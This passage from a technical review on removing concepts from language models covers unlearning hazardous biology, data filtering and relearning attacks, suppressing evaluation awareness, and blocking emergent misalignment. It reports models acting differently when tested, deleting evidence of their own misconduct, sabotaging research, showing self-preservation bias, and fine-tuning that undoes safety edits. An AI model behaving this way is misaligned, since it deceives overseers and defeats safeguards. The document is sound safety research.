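Recovery was more reliable when clauses shared variables. With shared variables, the proportion of networks that never recovered from training on other clauses fell from 54% to 17% for networks edited by gradient ascent, and from 17% to zero for those given the task-vector edit. If language models behave similarly, a concept that shares many of its internal mechanisms with related concepts could return when someone trains the model on those concepts. "Animal" would be especially likely to return, because ordinary text often mentions dogs, birds and fish.

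The formulas contained no clause nested inside another, so the study doesn't test a taxonomy directly. Researchers could do so with a small change, by giving the network one output for inputs where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are true and another for inputs where *x*₁ to *x*₄ are all true. The first condition would be the parent and the second the child, because every input that meets the second also meets the first. Researchers could then remove the parent and check the weights to see whether the child's neurons still contain it.

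## What this means for alignment uses

Many concepts that safety researchers want to remove are harder to remove than gender or part of speech. Dangerous biology covers many subjects and has no clear boundary, and the concept of being tested relates a model to its situation. Researchers have tried to remove both, and have also removed concepts during training to limit what a model learns. These uses differ in how much leakage and damage is acceptable.

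### Training a model to write like a novice

Hazardous biology takes in virology, genetics and laboratory methods, and nobody knows all the places where a model stores it. Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, avoid having to find them. They define what a model without the knowledge would write, then train the model to write that. Their method, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), has four steps:

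1. Take a text on the hazardous subject and compute the model's next-token probabilities three times: for the text alone, after a prefix that presents the author as an expert, and after one that presents the author as a novice.
2. Lower the probability of tokens that an expert is more likely to write than a novice, and raise the probability of tokens that a novice is more likely to write.
3. Train a small adapter on the early layers to match these target probabilities on hazardous texts, and the original model's predictions on safe texts.
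4. For smaller models, also train on passages sampled from the target probabilities, so that the model still writes fluently about the subject.

The target in step 2 is

P_target(*y* | text) ∝ P(*y* | text) · [P(*y* | novice, text) / P(*y* | expert, text)]^*η*,

where *η* sets the strength of the edit. Suppose the model is equally likely to continue a sentence with a technical term or a vague phrase. After the expert prefix the term has a probability of 0.8, and after the novice prefix 0.2. With *η* = 1, the term's weight is 0.5 × 0.2/0.8 = 0.125 and the phrase's is 0.5 × 0.8/0.2 = 2. Once the weights are rescaled to add up to one, the term's probability is only about 0.06.

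The table gives the percentage of correct answers on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions, where guessing scores 25%, and on MMLU, the general knowledge test.

| Model | Edit | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | None | 64.4 | 44.3 | 58.5 |
| Zephyr-7B | RMU | 30.5 | 27.3 | 57.5 |
| Zephyr-7B | ELM | 29.7 | 27.2 | 56.6 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | None | 71.3 | 46.7 | 63.7 |
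| Llama3-8B-Instruct | RMU | 46.2 | 31.9 | 56.5 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | ELM | 32.2 | 27.2 | 61.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | None | 82.7 | 61.8 | 80.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | ELM | 33.1 | 27.1 | 78.4 |

ELM brings all three models close to guessing on the erased subject and lowers their general knowledge scores by about two points. The safe texts in step 3 prevent much of the damage to general knowledge. Without them, Zephyr's MMLU score fell to 23.6%, no better than guessing. Like the contrast class in linear erasure, they define where the erased subject ends. Even with them, accuracy fell slightly on closely related harmless subjects.

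The biology scores depend on more than knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions. A model that had lost all its biology knowledge could still do this, so scores near 30% may partly reflect damage to how the model chooses between options.

Gandikota and colleagues also found that linear probes performed close to chance at every layer of the edited Zephyr, and that 5,000 steps of automated search failed to find a prompt that brought out a hazardous answer. But the probes were also near chance for RMU, which is easy to undo by retraining. ELM did no better in the PISCES paper's relearning test, although the topics there were mostly harmless.

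### Rebuilding an ability from harmless knowledge

Even removing all of the hazardous texts' content from a model might not remove the hazardous ability. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes knowledge, such as a particular fact, from capabilities, which come from combining many facts and skills. A model that has lost a method for attacking software could work it out again from ordinary programming knowledge, and the same might happen with a route for making a dangerous chemical.

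This resembles the information bound for parent and child concepts. If the harmless facts together determine the hazardous one, a developer can remove it only by deleting some of the harmless facts or weakening the model's ability to reason, and both the facts and the ability are valuable. Barez and colleagues add that deletion can create blind spots. A model that doesn't understand security vulnerabilities may fail to avoid them in code it writes.

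Barez and colleagues argue on conceptual grounds that a model can rebuild removed knowledge from what remains, but they don't measure how often this happens. Their argument should apply more to methods that follow from textbook principles than to results that someone had to discover in a laboratory. Rebuilding also depends on how well the model reasons, so the same gap in knowledge might stop a weak model but not a strong one. Tests of factual recall alone would miss a model's ability to rebuild knowledge. Barez and colleagues want evaluators to check whether the remaining knowledge can recreate the harmful ability, including over long interactions.

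### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep hazardous biology out of the model from the start. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, after filtering the documents in up to two stages:

1. A keyword search looks for at least two terms from a list drawn from 24,453 papers on the subject. About 92% of documents pass without further review.
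2. A small classifier, trained on examples labelled by experts and by a language model, reads the remaining documents and decides which to discard.

The filter used less than 1% of the computing power used for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and discarded every document the keyword search flagged, about 8 to 9% of the data. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. When they scored each answer separately, so that the model couldn't compare them, the filtered models did no better than chance on the hazardous questions.

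These results bear on the recombination argument because the filtered models kept much of their general biology knowledge yet couldn't supply the missing facts. But they were small models without training as assistants, and the questions tested recall rather than the ability to plan or carry out a project. A much stronger model might do better with the same gaps.

Filtering withstood fine-tuning far better than edits to a finished model did. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on up to 305 million tokens of hazardous biology text, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by circuit breaking, which trains adapters to make hidden states on hazardous text perpendicular to their original values. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models.

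The resistance is modest in absolute terms, as each attack took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors. An attacker may find it harder to obtain good training text, since the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make.

Filtered models can also use hazardous information that someone gives them. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions about abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the abstract was in the prompt. Circuit breaking prevented this, so it complements filtering, but no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. Training the filtered models on false biology didn't help and often raised their scores, perhaps because even wrong texts made the subject familiar.

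O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for propensities such as toxicity, which a model can show without knowing any particular fact. Earlier attempts to filter out toxic text did not produce models that reliably resisted attacks.

Later work has made filtering look stronger in some respects. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites experiments by Rathi and Radford in which filtering reduced performance on the unwanted subject more in larger models, up to 1.8 billion parameters. It also describes methods that confine knowledge of a subject to a small part of the weights during training, so the developer can delete that part before release or keep it in a version for trusted users. A one-billion-parameter model trained with *DETER*, which actively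 suppresses a subject during pretraining, needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text as a model trained with filtering alone to match an unfiltered model on medical papers.

But a model can resist relearning for reasons other than missing knowledge. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) points out that complete filtering makes the weights independent of the excluded documents but doesn't determine how fast the model will learn them. The researchers rewrote some attention weights in the *Deep Ignorance* models without changing any outputs. The unfiltered model then relearned more slowly than the strictly filtered one, although it had lost no knowledge. An attacker could presumably look for another rewriting of the weights that makes learning fast again. A developer who relies on a relearning test should therefore try several forms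 of attack.

This use requires the cleanest removal, because the safeguard fails if a single attempt gets through. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of recovering a usable answer, the chance that at least one of 300 attempts works is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If the weights are public, the removal must also withstand fine-tuning, nonlinear probes and edits to the hidden states. A company that keeps the weights private can accept more leakage, since it can monitor requests and block users. Some damage to other capabilities is acceptable in either case, particularly if the company can offer biologists another version.

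### Suppressing the sense of being tested

A model that behaves well only when it detects a test will look safer in evaluations than it is. Developers therefore try to suppress evaluation awareness, the model's detection that it is being tested, and check whether its behaviour gets worse. This concept is relational, but one of the things it relates is always the model itself, so researchers can look for a direction that separates tests from real use, as they can for "located in France".

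The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model, describes such an experiment. The researchers chose ten sparse-autoencoder features, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content", and four vectors derived from pairs of prompts. In one pair, one prompt described an AI undergoing a test and the other an AI talking to a user. The researchers steered the model away from one of these features or vectors at a time, at every token. The table shows how often the model took misaligned actions, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. The last column gives the rate for an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, without steering.

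| Scenarios | Model mentioned a test, before steering | Misaligned, before | Misaligned, after | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with a temptation to misbehave | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9% | about 11% |
| 50 on sabotaging research | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

Every vector reduced how often the model mentioned a test in the first set of scenarios, but only some made it misbehave. Ten random features, applied at the same strength as the chosen ones, produced no misaligned actions, so it's less likely that just any strong disturbance would have had the same effect. The control doesn't fully cover the four vectors from prompt pairs, because their lengths varied.

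Anthropic concludes that the model's good behaviour depends partly on evaluation awareness. It also gives two other possible explanations. The vectors might mix evaluation awareness with ethical behaviour, although nothing in the prompt pairs refers to ethics. Or the steering might have impaired the model's reasoning. In one transcript, the steered model deleted incriminating files without discussing it, whereas unsteered models that misbehave usually do.

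The strength of the edit is another source of doubt. Every input in an evaluation is a test, so the edit should make the hidden states resemble those from real use. Shifting them by the difference between the average test state and the average real-use state would at least match the averages. Anthropic instead tuned the strength by hand to get the largest visible effect without garbling the output, so the shift may have been too small or too large to match real use.

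In April 2026, Anthropic reported a similar experiment on an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. It used three vectors, for test awareness, sensitivity to monitoring, and behaving differently when observed. The controls were vectors from unrelated sentence pairs, such as a train arriving and a train leaving. Suppressing the three vectors made the model moderately more willing to cooperate with misuse, but had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. Even with steering, the model misbehaved less than unsteered Claude Opus 4.6.

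The company also looked for unstated awareness of being tested, using a tool that describes the model's hidden states in ordinary language. About 7.6% of the model's turns in simulated audits showed awareness of a test, mostly unstated, compared with about 0.3% of turns in real coding sessions. A probe trained on prompts with and without mentions of a test agreed only weakly with this tool. If two detectors disagree about where a concept is present, suppressing the direction one of them uses may leave much of the concept in place.

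Research on open models gives more reasons to expect leakage. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studies a model that outputs a marker tracking whether the prompt looks like an evaluation. A sentence stating that the scenario was not an evaluation reduced the marker almost to zero, and steering vectors worked less well. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) finds that a model can represent the difference between tests and ordinary requests without mentioning it or acting on it. Steering also had much less effect on models with 32 billion parameters than on those with 7 billion. That study's labels came from comparing standard benchmarks with real chats, so the direction may partly represent the style of benchmark questions.

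The problem is growing. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models and that its internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use, though the effects on behaviour were still modest.

For evaluations, an edit that removes a model's awareness of being tested has to last only as long as the test, and nobody will fine-tune the model to undo it. But the edit has to block every route by which that awareness affects behaviour, or the model may still act as if it were being tested. It also has to leave the model's judgement intact, or the test will find misbehaviour that would never occur in real use. Barez and colleagues suggest also removing a model's knowledge of its own situation before release, as a precaution. That removal would have to be more durable and do much less damage, since an assistant needs some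 of this knowledge to do its work, such as knowing which tools it has.

### Deleting a concept during fine-tuning

A developer can also delete a concept during training so that the model can't build on it. The main test case is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code began to praise dictators and recommend crimes. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared. The model seems to learn something about the kind of character who would write such code.

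Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for that character in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful training. The model read the same response twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that described the speaker as careful. Because the response was identical, the difference between the hidden states reflected the described speaker. For each of four subjects, including code and sports, Nadaf kept the four strongest directions of difference. The average overlap between subjects, measured in the same way as the overlap between relations, was 0.513, compared with 0.0008 by chance. The model therefore represents "reckless speaker" as a general concept, similarly across subjects.

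Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice and projected these directions out of the hidden states at three layers throughout training. The rate of misaligned answers to unrelated questions fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. Projecting out the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the directions to a model that had not been fine-tuned caused up to 45.4% of its answers to be misaligned.

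The random control is weak because random directions probably carry much less of the hidden state than the chosen ones do, and Nadaf did not run a control with directions that carry as much. Damage to the model's role as an assistant doesn't explain the result. The chosen directions overlapped with one that represents that role, but the rate was still 0.0% when Nadaf left that direction out of the edit.

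The edit also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. A score for how well it had learned to give bad advice fell from 0.902 to 0.000. This score comes from the same ratings as the misalignment rate, so it isn't independent evidence, but the result makes sense. Giving reckless medical advice is one kind of recklessness, so a model can't learn to do it while it is unable to represent recklessness. The method looks more promising when what the developer wants the model to learn is not an instance of the unwanted concept.

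When and where the directions were removed made a large difference. Projecting them out after fine-tuning, while the model wrote its answers, removed only 36% of the misalignment. Preventing the weights from changing along the directions during training had no effect (26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the restriction). Three edits to the weights after training also failed. After one of them, Nadaf extracted the directions again and found about 97% of them inside the subspace that the edit was meant to clear.

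Other experiments also suggest misalignment is hard to reverse after training. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice, which raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Steering the fine-tuned model towards honesty lowered the rate to 24.2% with one method and 20.8% with another.

Intervening during training can also backfire. Nadaf cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which steering a model away from the bad persona during fine-tuning raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. They suggest that training compensated for the steering. Projection may avoid this because it sets the component to zero instead of pushing it to the opposite side.

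*BLOCK-EM* (2026) limits how features can change during fine-tuning instead of deleting them. It first trains a misaligned model and finds sparse-autoencoder features that changed along with its behaviour. It selects those that cause misalignment when strengthened and reduce it when weakened. Then it repeats the fine-tuning from the original model, with a penalty if these features move in the harmful direction from their original levels. The model can still use the features at their usual strength, so this should do less damage than deletion. But the developer has to train a misaligned model to find the features, whereas Nadaf's method needs only the original model.

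Deletion may often be unnecessary. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only two of 12 open models. The models usually learned the intended task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided the misalignment in most cases and kept over 90% of task performance. Any method that deletes concepts should have to do better than early stopping.

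A deletion used during fine-tuning has to withstand the training process, though not an attacker. If a nonlinear trace of the concept helps to reduce the training loss, training can strengthen it. Leakage that looks harmless at the start could therefore matter by the end, so developers need to test the finished model with the edit switched off. They also need to measure how much the edit impairs the learning they intended, because a model that learns nothing will pass any test for unwanted generalisation.

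### Removing a concept to see whether behaviour depended on it

Researchers also remove concepts to find out what causes a behaviour. If some of the concept survives (leakage), the behaviour may continue, and researchers may wrongly conclude that it never depended on the concept. They may also attribute a change in behaviour to the concept's removal when collateral damage from the edit caused it.

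The experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows how hard it is to tell these apart. Suppose the model never misbehaves when it detects a test, and misbehaves at a rate *m* when it doesn't. Let *s* be the share of tests in which the edit removes the awareness, and *d* the additional misbehaviour that comes from damage. The observed rate is then roughly

*s* · *m* + *d*.

An observed rate of 9% could mean that the edit worked perfectly and *m* is 9%, that it worked half the time and *m* is 18%, or that *m* is zero and damage caused all the misbehaviour. The results with random features suggest that *d* is small, provided that those features disturb the model as much as the chosen vectors do. No control in the experiment measures *s*. A drop in how often the model mentions tests is a poor substitute for that measurement, because the model can recognise a test without saying so.

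A result of no change is harder to interpret, because the edit may have missed the concept. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether evaluation awareness was distorting a self-preservation score in Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B. Suppressing awareness barely changed the score, but words indicating awareness appeared in only 0.8% of the model's reasoning to begin with, so there was little visible awareness to suppress. Steering in the opposite direction raised that figure to 5.2% and lowered the score from 56.7% to 39.9%. Since the steering can change the score, the lack of change under suppression probably means that awareness had little influence on the original score.

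Nadaf's result after fine-tuning is ambiguous in the same way. The projection removed 36% of the misalignment, and the rest could come from other causes or from parts of the concept that the projection missed. Researchers could narrow this down by training new probes, including nonlinear ones, on the edited hidden states and by repeating the edit at several strengths. A control that moves the hidden states equally far in unrelated directions would help estimate the damage.

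A diagnostic can work with much more leakage than a safeguard can. If half of a concept survives, the effect on behaviour may shrink but will often remain visible, and a clear change is still evidence that the concept matters. The greater danger for a diagnostic is collateral damage, which can change behaviour even where the concept has no influence. To show that a behaviour does not depend on a concept, researchers need to remove nearly all of the concept, or at least establish an upper limit on how much remains. This stricter standard applies to evaluations meant to show that a model would behave equally well without its sense of being tested.
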